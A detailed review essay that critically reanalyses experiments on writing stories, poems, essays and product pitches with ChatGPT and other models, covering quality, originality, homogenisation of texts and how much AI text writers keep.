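On day 2, Human Confirmation stories scored lowest. After adjustment for the students' creativity scores, writing background and English, they scored 0.34 points below Human Creativity stories and 0.32 below Copilot stories. Scores for Human Creativity and Copilot stories did not clearly differ.

The change from day 1 to day 2 was 0.41 points worse for Human Confirmation than for Copilot, and about 0.3 points worse than for Human Creativity. Hosanagar and Ahn report no significance test for these differences.

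But the change scores are probably not the best guide. Subtracting day 1 scores makes a comparison more precise only if they predict day 2 scores well, and here they hardly did. A student who scored a point higher on day 1 scored, on average, only 0.05 to 0.20 points higher on day 2, depending on the group. The Copilot group also happened to start lowest, which exaggerates its improvement. If we adjust for day 1 scores only as far as they predict day 2 scores, both groups score a little under 0.3 points higher than Human Confirmation. This is a small effect, about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual ratings.

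The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity is also less certain than the published p-values indicate. Hosanagar and Ahn seem to have treated the four ratings of each story as independent, much as Doshi and Hauser did with their dozen ratings per story. Their standard error for the unadjusted gap is 0.103, but it should be about 0.14 if two ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3. The unadjusted gap of 0.28 would then be right at the usual threshold for significance, and the adjusted gap of 0.34 somewhat above it.

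Readers did not find the human-planned stories more original. Compared with Human Confirmation stories, Human Creativity stories scored 0.46 points higher for coherence, 0.30 higher for interestingness and 0.29 higher for writing quality, but 0.04 lower for originality. Copilot stories had smaller advantages on the first three scores and almost the same originality score as Human Confirmation stories. The students' planning seems to have mainly made the stories more coherent and interesting.

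### Why the AI-planned stories scored lower

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT 3.5 came up with worse plots than the students did. If so, the weakness does not show up on the word-listing creativity test that Doshi and Hauser used, where ChatGPT averaged 85.7 and the students 82.2.

The rules may also have caused the deficit. Human Confirmation students who disliked an ending were not allowed to type a better one, as someone using ChatGPT at home can. One complained of struggling to redirect the story "without giving it ideas/examples/nudges". The deficit may therefore not apply to ordinary AI drafting, in which the writer can say what should happen next.

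Human Confirmation students may instead have stopped caring and approved the first passable version. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". Students in the Human Creativity and Copilot groups rated their satisfaction with the process 0.68 and 0.58 points higher on seven-point scales than Human Confirmation students did. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to want to use the same process again.

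Swapping the outlines would help to separate these explanations. Some students would use ChatGPT to turn another student's outline into a story. If their stories were as good as the Human Creativity group's, the quality of the plan would explain the result. If they were as weak as the Human Confirmation group's, students' attachment to their own plan would look more important.

Hosanagar and Ahn argue that the choice of model should affect the differences between their groups less than it affects the time savings. This is doubtful for planning, because the experiment compared students' plots with those of ChatGPT 3.5, and a model that writes better plots could shrink or reverse the gap.

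### Nobody wrote unaided on day 2

All three groups used ChatGPT on day 2, so there is no unaided group to compare them with. Any group's change between the two days then has two parts:

$$\text{change}_g=\tau_g+\delta$$

Here τ is the effect of the kind of AI help a group received, and δ is how much its scores would have changed without AI, through practice, tiredness or running out of ideas. The experiment cannot separate the two. If scores would have risen by 0.1 points without AI, then AI lowered quality by 0.25 points under Human Confirmation and raised it by 0.04 under Human Creativity. If scores would have fallen by 0.2 points, AI raised quality in every group.

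We can still compare the groups with each other, because δ should be about the same for all of them and cancels out. So we can say that Human Creativity led to better stories than Human Confirmation, but not that either was better or worse than writing alone. A fourth group that wrote unaided on both days would have made that comparison possible.

The time savings have the same weakness. Students reported spending 36.2% less time on the second story, with no clear difference between the groups. Drafting time fell by 68.6%, while editing time rose. Practice may explain some of the saving, but writing one short story is unlikely to make people draft the next one three times as fast.

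The missing group matters more for the claim that AI helped weaker writers catch up. Hosanagar and Ahn base this claim partly on how poorly day 1 quality predicted day 2 quality. The prediction would be imperfect even without AI, because four ratings are a noisy measure of quality. A student who scored badly on day 1 may have been given harsh readers, in which case the next score will usually be higher. If ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3, this noise alone would reduce a slope of 1 to about 0.63. Day-to-day variation in how well people write would reduce it further. The observed slopes of 0.05 to 0.20 are low, but we don't know how low they would have been without ChatGPT.

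The creativity test is better evidence, since students took it separately. Their scores predicted story quality on day 1 but not on day 2, which fits the idea that AI evens out differences between writers. But the drop in the slope relating scores to quality is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

### How much variety a human plan preserves

Hosanagar and Ahn measured the similarity of the stories in the same way as Doshi and Hauser.

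| Stories | Similarity to the group average | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Human Creativity | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Copilot | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| Human Confirmation | 0.779 | 0.592 |

Stories that ChatGPT both planned and wrote were the most alike, with a similarity score of 0.779, up from 0.647 on day 1. When students planned the stories and ChatGPT wrote them, the score rose about half as much, to 0.710. These results help separate the effects of plot and prose. ChatGPT wrote the text in both groups, so the difference between them comes from the planning. The rise to 0.710 happened even though every student had invented the plot. ChatGPT's prose and the details it added are the likely causes, but this comparison is between different days, so the rise could include a change that had nothing to do with AI.

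Students in the Human Creativity group planned their stories and had AI draft them. Their stories were more varied than those of the Copilot group, who shared every stage with ChatGPT, and about equal in quality. Copilot students could write as much of their own text as they liked, but they could also take ideas from ChatGPT, and the result suggests that many did.

The genre scores need more caution. GPT-4o sorted the stories into nine genres, and a story could belong to several. Young adult fiction dominated on day 1 and became much less common with AI, while fantasy, crime and science fiction increased. Only the Human Confirmation group's stories became more uniform in genre, but they also averaged 4.07 genres each, compared with 3.45 on day 1, and stories with more genres overlap more by chance. The published margins of error also look too narrow. They are about the size one would get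 by counting every pair of stories as separate evidence, and the 278 stories from day 1 make 38,503 pairs.

### Editing an AI poem

Human Confirmation students could not edit the text. In *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*, McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024) tested the effect of letting people edit, using poems instead of stories. In their first experiment, people wrote more creative poems alone than when they edited a finished AI poem with software tools. In their second, this deficit disappeared when people created the poem together with the AI.

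This is the most direct evidence among the four studies that starting from an AI draft can make the result less creative than unaided work. It does not show that co-creation makes the result more creative, because co-creators only avoided the deficit, which left them roughly where they would have been without AI. The paper's conclusion that they "reap the benefits" of AI therefore goes too far. Poems may also be a harsh test of AI drafting, because so much of a poem is its wording. Someone given every line of a poem has less left to invent than someone given the first draft of a story, who can still change what happens.

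McGuire and colleagues explain the difference through **creative self-efficacy**, people's belief that they can do creative work. On this account, correcting a machine's poem makes people feel less capable, so they write less creatively. A later paper, *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, gives figures from the second experiment. Co-creators averaged 4.62 for creative self-efficacy and editors 3.74 (p = 0.003). Expert judges gave the co-creators' poems an average creativity score of 14.70 and the editors' poems 12.53 (p = 0.026).

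To test an explanation like this, researchers usually run a **mediation analysis**, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. In its simplest form it uses two equations:

$$M=i_1+aT+\varepsilon_1$$

$$Y=i_2+c'T+bM+\varepsilon_2$$

Here *T* is 1 for co-creators and 0 for editors, *M* is self-efficacy and *Y* is the creativity of the poem. The coefficient *a* is how much co-creation raises self-efficacy, and *b* is how much more creative the poem is for each extra point of self-efficacy among people in the same role. The effect of co-creation on creativity that passes through self-efficacy is *a* times *b*, and *c′* is the rest of the effect. From the averages, *a* is 0.88 and the total effect is 2.17, so self-efficacy would explain the whole effect if *b* were about 2.5.

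Random assignment makes *a* trustworthy, because the two groups differed only in the role they were given. It doesn't make *b* trustworthy, because confidence wasn't assigned at random. Good poets probably feel more capable and write better poems, which would produce a positive *b* even if confidence had no effect. People could also feel capable because they can see that their poem has turned out well.

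Anchoring is a simpler explanation. If the AI's poems are less creative than people's own, edited versions that stay close to them will also be less creative, however confident the editor feels. Co-creators can add their own material before the text is settled, so they would score higher on both creativity and self-efficacy. The mediation analysis would then attribute some of the effect of that material to self-efficacy.

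Independent evidence also suggests that AI help can lower creative self-efficacy. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, participants' confidence in using creativity to solve problems fell from 4.10 to 3.67 after they did a creative task with AI. The control group showed no significant change, but this alone doesn't establish that the two groups' changes differed. PsyPost's *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?* reports similar research by Faiella and Zielińska, in which people felt less creative when they used AI. Those with more practice were more confident in their ability to create with it, so the effect may fade.

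These findings support the first step of the explanation, that AI help lowers confidence, but not the second, that lower confidence leads to worse work. Hosanagar and Ahn's results are slight evidence against the second step. Human Confirmation students were less confident of reaching their writing goals than the other groups, by 0.80 and 1.03 points out of seven, but readers found their stories just as original. However, these students wrote none of the text, so their confidence had few ways to affect it.

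Li, Liang and colleagues also found that people who had started a story from an AI draft did not become clearly more or less confident about creative writing than people who had written alone. But the question was about future writing with the same kind of help, so the answers reflect people's confidence in ChatGPT as well as in themselves.

A better test would change people's confidence without changing their role. Researchers could, for example, give randomly chosen editors encouraging feedback on an earlier poem. If those editors then wrote more creative poems than the other editors, the explanation would have much stronger support.

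### Sentence and paragraph suggestions for essays

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues found that longer AI suggestions led to better argumentative essays than shorter ones. In the experiments described so far, less AI text went with better work, or at least no worse. Dhillon and colleagues asked 131 people to write three short essays over Zoom: one alone, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence on request, and one with GPT-3 suggesting the next paragraph. Two people rated the essays from 1 to 7. Sentence suggestions lowered quality by 0.29 points, and paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. The researchers think that judging one sentence at a time interrupts the writer's argument, whereas a paragraph gives the writer enough structure to build on.

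The harm from sentence suggestions is better supported than the gain from paragraph suggestions. The published standard error is 0.13 for sentences but only 0.06 for paragraphs, although the same 131 people wrote under both conditions. The two standard errors are almost identical for the number of edits and of errors. If the standard error for paragraphs should also be about 0.13 here, the gain is not statistically significant.

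Even if the suggestions do improve essays, they might not improve stories. A competent paragraph will often fit an essay on a set question because the essay's shape is fairly predictable, but the next paragraph of a story may decide what happens. The essay writers were less satisfied with their work when they had either kind of suggestion, by about two points out of twenty, so satisfaction was a poor guide to quality here.

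### Does a human plan protect quality?

| Study | Writing | What the person did | Compared with | Readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Liang and colleagues | 200–250-word stories | Revised an AI draft | Writing alone (own choice) | Not published by type of help |
| Li, Liang and colleagues | 200–250-word stories | Wrote a draft for AI to polish | Writing alone (own choice) | Not published by type of help |
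| Hosanagar and Ahn | 1,000-word stories | Planned, then approved AI text | Approving an AI plan and text | Quality 0.34 higher (1–7), originality level |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | 1,000-word stories | Shared every stage with AI | Approving an AI plan and text | Quality 0.32 higher (1–7), originality level |
| McGuire and colleagues | Poems | Edited an AI poem | Writing alone | Less creative |
| McGuire and colleagues | Poems | Created the poem with AI | Editing an AI poem | More creative |
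| Dhillon and colleagues | Argumentative essays | Wrote with AI sentences | Writing alone | Quality 0.29 lower (1–7) |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Argumentative essays | Wrote with AI paragraphs | Writing alone | Quality 0.18 higher (1–7) |

Only one of the four studies, by Hosanagar and Ahn, tested whether keeping the ideas and outline human protects quality. Their answer is a qualified yes. Students' own plans led to slightly better stories than ChatGPT 3.5 plans that the students could not alter. But Copilot stories, which students did not plan alone, were about as good as those from students' own plans. The study also had no unaided stories from day 2, so we can't tell whether a human plan protects the quality students would have reached without AI.

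McGuire and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but co-creators wrote some of the lines in addition to planning, and the writing could equally explain their advantage over editors. Dhillon and colleagues did not vary who planned the essay.

A fuller test would separate planning from drafting by comparing four groups, one for each combination of human or model planner and human or model writer. Hosanagar and Ahn ran the two groups in which the model writes. Doshi and Hauser ran something close to the other two, in which a person writes, but with much shorter stories and only a premise for a plan. Li, Hu and colleagues instead used a relay in which people and models took over from each other.

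## Experiments in which writers use a chatbot freely

Hosanagar and Ahn told their students which parts of a story ChatGPT could write. Jo and Raghavan let writers ask a chatbot for whatever they liked, so their results depend on the writers' habits as well as on the model.

In the first of two preregistered studies, 200 Prolific workers from the US and Britain wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 different workers wrote 100 to 125 words promoting a camera, using a short list of facts such as its colours and battery life. Product pitches aren't stories, but the second study was larger and produced clearer results.

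### A chatbot, two rewards and a plan

In each study, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to write alone and half to write with access to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Within each half, they randomly chose some people to be offered a bonus for being more original than other participants, and offered the rest a bonus for technical quality. For stories, quality meant clear organisation and correct grammar, spelling and punctuation. They told the second group that creativity would not count.

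This made four equal groups, so the researchers could measure the effect of AI under each reward and the effect of each reward with and without AI.

Story writers spent up to five minutes planning before anyone had access to AI. They filled in boxes for the main character, setting, conflict, resolution and plot. The story had to be in the first person, take place within a day and centre on a decision or dilemma, which probably made the stories in every group more alike. Writers then had 20 minutes to write, with their plan on the screen. Those in the AI groups also had a chat window beside the text box, where they could send up to 15 requests, and they could paste the replies into their stories.

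The planning phase gave every story a human starting point, unlike the AI premises in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. It also gave the researchers a baseline. They could subtract any difference between two groups' plans from the difference between their finished stories:

$$\Delta=(D^{\text{final}}_1-D^{\text{final}}_2)-(D^{\text{plan}}_1-D^{\text{plan}}_2)$$

Here *D* is the average similarity within a group. The groups' plans were about equally varied, so this adjustment hardly changed the results. The adjustment is only a rough check, because outlines and finished stories are different kinds of text. Pitch writers had no planning phase.

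Everyone in the AI groups had to send the chatbot at least one request, though they could ignore the reply. Without this rule, some of them would have written unaided, and the experiment would have underestimated the effect of using AI. But the rule also made people who would normally avoid chatbots use one, so the results may not match what happens when use is voluntary.

The software saved each text every five seconds, along with the requests and replies, so Jo and Raghavan could see when a writer pasted in a draft and what happened to it afterwards. They also used the snapshots to look for cheating in the unaided groups, since people composing a story normally pause and delete text. They excluded one person who barely did either.

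### What writers asked for

Most writers who were free to use AI as they liked asked it for a complete draft, at least at first. In the story study, 91% did, even though they had just planned a story of their own, and in the pitch study, 83% did.

Some writers then pasted in the draft and edited it, some asked for changes or a new version, and others disliked it and wrote their own story. Story writers exchanged an average of 3.57 turns with the model, and 23 of them asked for three or more full drafts. The later drafts were closer to the finished human stories, perhaps because the writers gave better instructions or had edited the text before asking again. Pitch writers sent about three requests each. About 60% of these were for drafting, 28% for creative advice and 7% for editing.

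After the session, many writers described the first draft as disappointing. The drafts also resembled one another. Many began with the narrator waking up somewhere, or giving a name and then describing their own temperament and motives.

First drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts were on the embedding measures, and 36% more similar on measures of wording. These percentages depend on where each similarity scale starts, a problem that also affected Doshi and Hauser's figures. Jo and Raghavan therefore also calculated how much of the drafts' extra similarity remained at the end:

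$$R=\frac{D_{\text{AI, final}}-D_{\text{unaided}}}{D_{\text{AI, first draft}}-D_{\text{unaided}}}$$

An *R* of 100% means the finished texts are as alike as the first drafts, and an *R* of zero means they are as varied as unaided writing. The table shows results from MiniLM, a widely used embedding model, with 95% margins of error for *R*.

| Text and reward | First drafts: similarity above unaided | Finished texts: similarity above unaided | Share remaining (*R*) |
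|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% (±18) |
| Stories, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% (±19) |
| Pitches, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% (±23) |
| Pitches, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% (±21) |

Story writers removed most of the extra similarity under both rewards. Pitch writers aiming for quality left about two thirds of it in place.

*R* measures how far a group moved away from the model's first drafts, however its members did so. If someone reads a draft, closes it and writes a different story, that story also counts towards the fall in similarity from first draft to finished text, so editing does not explain the whole fall.

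The snapshots show similarity falling during the session, but editing may not be the cause. Jo and Raghavan included a story in the analysis only once it had at least 200 words. Three minutes in, almost everyone with 200 words would have pasted in an AI draft. As slower writers reached 200 words with their own text, average similarity would fall even if nobody edited anything. The comparison of first drafts with finished texts avoids most of this problem.

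### How much similarity was left

Finished texts written with AI were still more alike than unaided ones. Jo and Raghavan compared them in two studies, using seven embedding models, under one reward for quality and another for originality. Texts written with AI were significantly more similar at the 5% level in 19 of the 28 tests: 12 of 14 under the quality reward and 7 of 14 under the originality reward.

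The 28 tests are best treated as four comparisons, each measured in seven ways, because the seven models score the same texts and tend to agree. AI clearly reduced variety in the two comparisons where people aimed for quality, but where they aimed for originality, the result depends more on the choice of measure.

Writing in the AI groups converged even though participants could reject or rewrite anything the chatbot produced, and the story writers had their own plans. Nguyen and colleagues, who gave people and AI fixed roles, found that groups generally kept more variety when people produced the final text, but noted that free conversation with a chatbot remained to be tested. Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that control over the final text reduces convergence but doesn't eliminate it.

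### Different words, similar stories

The measures of wording, which detect repeated text directly, gave a different result for stories. One measures how much a compression program can shrink a set of stories, since repeated phrases compress more. Another counts the different two- or three-word sequences in the stories. By most of these measures, the AI's first drafts were more repetitive than unaided stories, but the finished AI-assisted stories were not.

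Jo and Raghavan suggest that writers changed the wording while leaving the deeper narrative structure and style alone. Two invented openings show how this can happen:

- "The rain had stopped. I kept the letter."
- "The bus was empty. I opened the card."

These have no two-word sequence in common, but they share a rhythm, a narrator and a kind of event. Comparing embeddings can reveal such similarities even when counting repeated phrases does not.

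Part of the similarity that remained is probably in style. Two of the seven embedding models represent style more than content. AI-assisted stories were more alike under both rewards when measured with one of these models, but only under the quality reward when measured with the other. The remaining five models mix style with content. Comparing plain plot summaries of the finished stories would help show how much the plots converged.

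The difference in wording may also have reversed rather than disappeared. On the compression measure, finished AI-assisted stories scored 0.083 points below unaided ones under the originality reward and 0.100 below under the quality reward. AI-assisted first drafts had scored higher than unaided ones, by smaller margins of 0.082 and 0.063. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect greater similarity with AI but not less, as Jo and Raghavan warn in a footnote.

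A reversal is somewhat plausible, because people writing under time pressure fall back on common phrases, and a story that mixes a person's phrases with a model's draws on two vocabularies. If the reversal happened, AI made the language of these stories more varied even though it made the stories as a whole more alike.

Pitches written with AI were still more similar to one another on two measures of shared wording, under both rewards. Every pitch had to include the same facts, and a 100-word text leaves less room to rework the phrasing.

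### How much AI text people kept

To measure how much of the model's wording ended up in each text, Jo and Raghavan calculated **adoption**. They cut the finished text into overlapping runs of words, then looked for each run in the model's replies. A run counts as AI text if it appears in a reply and was not already in the request that produced it:

$$A=\frac{\text{runs that came from the model}}{\text{all runs in the finished text}}$$

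Suppose a writer asks the model to "start with a card on the back seat". The model generates, "The card lay on the back seat, addressed to him." The writer changes this to "The card lay on the back seat, unsigned and still damp."

The finished sentence has eleven words, which make nine runs of three consecutive words. Five of these runs appear in the chatbot's reply: "the card lay", "card lay on", "lay on the", "on the back" and "the back seat". The writer's request already contained the last two, so they count as the writer's own. Adoption is therefore 3 out of 9, or 33%.

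Jo and Raghavan used runs of three words for pitches but ten for stories. With ten-word runs, the sentence above would have an adoption score of zero, because neither of its two runs appears in the reply. Someone could change every tenth word of an AI story and score zero while keeping 90% of its words. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in practice, since the scores in the story study correlated at 0.94 or more with scores based on shorter runs and with a version that used embeddings to catch paraphrased sentences.

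The adoption score can still miss borrowed ideas, because a writer who takes the model's plot twist but describes it in quite different sentences will score low.

Most writers kept nearly all of the model's text in their stories or hardly any of it, so an average adoption score would describe few of them. Writers with low scores still sent the chatbot just under three requests on average.

Jo and Raghavan split the writers who had AI into heavy and light adopters at the median adoption score, then compared each group with the unaided writers who had the same reward. Heavy adopters' texts were significantly more alike than unaided texts in 22 of 28 tests, while light adopters' texts were in only 6.

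Five of those six tests came from pitches written for the quality bonus. In that group, even people who kept relatively little AI wording wrote pitches that resembled one another. They may have borrowed the model's selling points or its order of presentation, so AI probably makes texts alike in ways other than copied sentences.

### Why heavy and light adopters differ

Heavy adopters reported more experience of writing with AI than light adopters. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 1.84 compared with 1.26 in the story study, and 2.14 compared with 1.68 in the pitch study. Among pitch writers, the two groups hardly differed in their experience with AI in general. The researchers asked these questions after the session, so people who had just relied heavily on a chatbot may have rated themselves as more familiar with it.

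A separate experiment, which asked participants about their actual past use of AI, supports the link. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, had 360 Italian-speaking participants, mostly students, write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something with their thoughts, and gave 212 of them unrestricted access to ChatGPT. Those who reported using AI more often in the previous year sent more requests, and their texts shared more vocabulary with ChatGPT's replies. People who owned more books relied on it less.

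These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of using the model's text, because the writers chose how much of it to keep. Suppose half the writers have an unusual style and ignore AI, while the other half write conventional stories and accept its drafts. Heavy adopters' stories will then be more alike than light adopters', even if the drafts are no more conventional than what those writers would have written alone.

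The unaided group contains both sorts of writer. Comparing it with light adopters therefore understates AI's harm to variety, and comparing it with heavy adopters overstates it. At least one participant, a novelist who objected to using AI for creative writing, fits the example.

A fairer test would change the software slightly so that a random half of the AI group could read the chatbot's replies but not paste them. That half would probably adopt less text for reasons unrelated to their style, so any difference in variety between the halves would come from the restriction.

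### What the originality reward changed

Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. The difference was significant on six of the seven embedding measures. For stories, the difference was not significant at the 5% level on any of the seven.

Jo and Raghavan expressed the size of the effect as the share of AI's homogenisation that the originality reward offset:

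$$\rho=1-\frac{\Delta_{\text{originality}}}{\Delta_{\text{quality}}}$$

Here Δ is how much more alike AI-assisted texts were than unaided texts under each reward. For pitches, the MiniLM figures give a ρ of 1 − 0.030/0.117, or about 74%. Three other general-purpose embedding models gave values between 66% and 79%. The two style models gave 8% and 28%, with wide margins of error, so it is less clear that the reward protected variety in style.

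For stories, the MiniLM estimate was that the reward offset 30% of the homogenisation, with a margin of error of 85 percentage points. The reward could have offset all of the homogenisation or none of it, so this result doesn't show whether the reward had an effect.

The uncertainty was less visible in the first version of the paper. Its abstract, which the machine learning conference ICML also lists, says that Jo and Raghavan found more diverse writing among participants rewarded for originality. At that point they had only the story study, and three of the seven embedding measures showed a statistically significant effect among writers with AI. The latest version reports the same estimates to three decimal places, but those effects are no longer statistically significant.

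The change came from how uncertainty was calculated. The first version used a standard significance test, and the latest uses the jackknife, which accounts for the dependence between similarity scores. The latest abstract still says that incentives can moderate homogenisation in both writing tasks, a stronger claim than the story results support.

If the originality reward works mainly by changing how people use AI, it should increase variety more among AI users than among people writing alone. For pitches, a direct test found this on three of the seven embedding measures. But the reward also made unaided pitches more varied on three measures, including both style models, so some of its effect did not depend on the chatbot. For stories, no measure clearly showed either effect.

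Pitch writers may have responded more strongly because they started without a plan, which left the chatbot to supply more of the content. It may also be easier to see how to make a camera advert stand out than a story. The studies differed in too many ways to decide between these explanations. The pitch study also had a larger sample, which gave it a better chance of finding an effect.

### A scarce prize and a pass mark

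Besides rewarding different things, the two bonuses differed in how many participants could earn them. Only some could win the originality bonus, because it depended on how a text compared with other people's, whereas in principle everyone could earn the quality bonus by meeting fixed standards.

This affects how willing writers are to submit a chatbot's first draft. If the bonus requires clear organisation and correct spelling, a competent draft may already earn it, and more work brings no extra money. If only the best entries win, a draft that anyone could get from the same chatbot is unlikely to win. Writers competing for a prize might therefore work harder and change more of the draft, even if the prize were for quality.

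To separate the effect of the goal from that of the type of prize, researchers would need to add a scarce prize for the best technical quality and a reward for meeting a fixed standard of originality. That standard would be awkward to set, because originality usually means difference from other people's work.

Atzori and colleagues had all their participants write for creativity ratings but varied how they were paid. Some competed in groups of four for a single prize, some earned money for every point, and the rest entered a lottery in which ratings didn't affect their chances. The type of payment had no clear effect on the ratings or on how people used ChatGPT.

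This is only weak reason to think that the goal mattered more than the scarcity of the prize in Jo and Raghavan's pitch study. The competition raised creativity ratings by an estimated 0.10 points out of ten compared with the lottery, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to +0.44, and the top of that range is as large as the effect of offering ChatGPT at all. Atzori and colleagues also measured people's individual results but didn't measure how alike their texts were, so a competition could have increased variety without affecting their figures.

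Jo and Raghavan did not award the bonuses as described. They paid a flat $1 for every story and 50 cents for every pitch, and participants learned this too late for it to affect their writing. Nobody rated originality, so the experiment shows only whether people promised a bonus for originality differed more from one another, not whether readers would have found their work more original.

### The quality scores

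Jo and Raghavan also used an AI model, GPT-6-Luna, instead of human readers to measure technical quality. For stories, it scored organisation and mechanics (grammar, spelling and punctuation) from 1 to 4 each. They told it to ignore originality, creativity and emotional impact. They ran it three times on each story, took the middle score for each criterion and added the two, giving a total between 2 and 8.

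The three runs gave the same total for 59.5% of stories and totals within a point for 94.5%. One person also scored 40 of the 200 stories. The model's total matched the person's for 62.5% of these and was within one point for 97.5%, and the correlation between their totals was 0.867. The model's totals were a quarter of a point lower on average, entirely because of its marks for grammar, spelling and punctuation.

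This is good agreement for such a simple marking scheme. With only 40 stories, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.93. A bigger limitation is that only one person did the checking, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed with each other.

The agreement figures also combine AI-assisted and unaided stories, but comparing the two groups requires the judge to score both by the same standard. If it gave every assisted story half a point too much, perhaps because it scores prose like its own more highly, the comparison would be off by half a point. Its scores would still correlate well with the person's, because most of the variation comes from differences between individual stories. Reporting the agreement separately for each group would reveal this bias.

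For pitches, the judge scored whether the text included the required facts and communicated them clearly. It was instructed not to penalise extra claims about the product, so a pitch could get full marks even if the chatbot had invented a waterproof case. The check against a human marker covered only stories.

These scores measure competent writing, so even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't show whether free use of a chatbot makes a text more creative. Atzori and colleagues have better evidence, because four people rated each text blind for creativity on a ten-point scale. Texts by people who had ChatGPT scored 0.40 points higher on average, about a third of a standard deviation.

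That figure includes the 49 people with access who never sent a request. If access alone made no difference to them, the effect on those who used the chatbot was about 0.40 divided by 0.77 (the share who used it), or 0.52 points. This calculation keeps the benefit of random assignment because it doesn't compare people who chose to use ChatGPT with people who chose not to.

Atzori and colleagues draw two further conclusions that lack this protection. They report that ratings rose with the number of requests up to about eight, then fell. But people who send fifteen requests may do so because their text is going badly. They also report that texts sharing more vocabulary with ChatGPT's replies received higher creativity ratings. If that link is causal, keeping more AI text would raise an individual writer's ratings, even though the people who kept more of it in Jo and Raghavan's studies produced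 the least varied work.

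## Experiments in which people and AI take turns on one story

In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, a writer and a chatbot worked on the same text together, so the researchers had to reconstruct afterwards who wrote what. A **transmission chain** avoids this problem by giving each contributor a separate turn. One person receives a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on, as in the game of broken telephone (Acerbi, *From Storytelling to Facebook*, 2022). The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study memory. In creative writing experiments, contributors may change the story, and the researchers keep every version.

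Suppose one contributor invents a night-bus driver and a birthday card, the next makes the driver a woman, and a third cuts the card. The finished story would contain no trace of the card, but the saved versions would show who introduced it, how long it lasted and who removed it. If some contributors are people and others are AI, we can also see whether a human idea survives rewriting by a model.

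### A network of storytellers

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), stories passed between neighbouring places on a five-by-five grid instead of along a single line. In each of 25 rounds, the contributor at each place picked a story from a neighbouring place and elaborated on it. Every grid began with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his key until he hears his cat playing with it behind the locked door.

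One network had only people, one had only GPT-4o, and one had both. The people did not know that any of the stories might come from AI. Another 100 people then gave the stories blind ratings for creativity.

| Network | Average creativity (1–5) | Change in creativity, first to last rounds | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.880 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.860 |
| People only | 2.48 | No rise | 0.823 |

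The AI-only network had the highest average diversity, but its diversity fell by 0.034 over time. The mixed network's diversity rose by 0.098, and it ended as the most diverse of the three. On average, its stories were no more creative than those of the people-only network.

People working with other people wrote the least varied stories, partly because they kept more of the shared starting story. John, his cat and his keys survived to the last round in the people-only network, whereas GPT-4o soon replaced them with dreams and celestial dancing. Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the words in the stories, giving more weight to rarer words, so a network that kept John and the cat was bound to score low. The instructions may also matter. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) found that people strayed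 further than the model, but participants in that study were asked to retell a story, not to elaborate on it.

Each condition had 625 contributions, exactly the number that one network of 25 places produces in 25 rounds, so each condition was a single network. A story that catches on early can shape everything that follows, so a second run might have gone differently. The significance tests don't account for this, because they treat related stories as independent. The mixed network was also less evenly mixed than the paper indicates. It had 254 people, which leaves 371 of its 625 turns (59%) to GPT-4o.

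*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* reports a larger experiment with the same kind of design, involving 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. AI-only networks again lost diversity over time. This time, the mixed networks combined high creativity with the highest diversity. Networks that combined different models, such as GPT and Claude, got part of the benefit without any people, which suggests that some of it comes from having contributors that write differently, human or not.

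### A relay with six jobs

Everyone in Shiiku and colleagues' networks had the same job. Li, Hu and colleagues divided the work into stages to find out where in the process a human contribution matters most:

1. A planner sketches the characters, conflict and plot.
2. A writer turns the plan into a draft.
3. A reviewer comments on the draft and suggests how to make it more creative.
4. A reviser rewrites the story.
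5. Another reviewer comments on the revised version.
6. Another reviser produces the final story.

Each chain produced a draft of a story and two revisions. Contributors saw the writing prompt and the latest material but not all of the earlier material, so the last reviser never read the original plan.

In all-human chains, a different person did each of the six jobs. In all-AI chains, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did all of them. The other four conditions gave people one kind of job (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and left the rest to the model. The researchers aimed for 24 chains per condition, six for each of four prompts.

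After exclusions, 427 story versions remained, from 153 chains and 333 human contributors. The researchers had discarded 40 versions, some of which told the same story about a dragon and a world without pain, which several people in different chains had supposedly thought up independently. A separate group of 227 readers rated the versions, with four readers for each.

Readers gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Diversity, measured with embeddings, was 0.19 for all-AI chains and 0.53 for all-human ones. Li, Hu and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with the earlier network experiment by Shiiku and colleagues. The creativity results are consistent, but Shiiku and colleagues found higher average diversity with AI alone than with people alone. The two experiments measured diversity differently, and Li, Hu and colleagues gave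 contributors a prompt instead of a complete story to build on.

Two of the all-AI chains show how similar the stories could be. Both are about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. For the same prompt, one human chain's story was about an AI becoming conscious, and another's was about scientists who feared this would happen.

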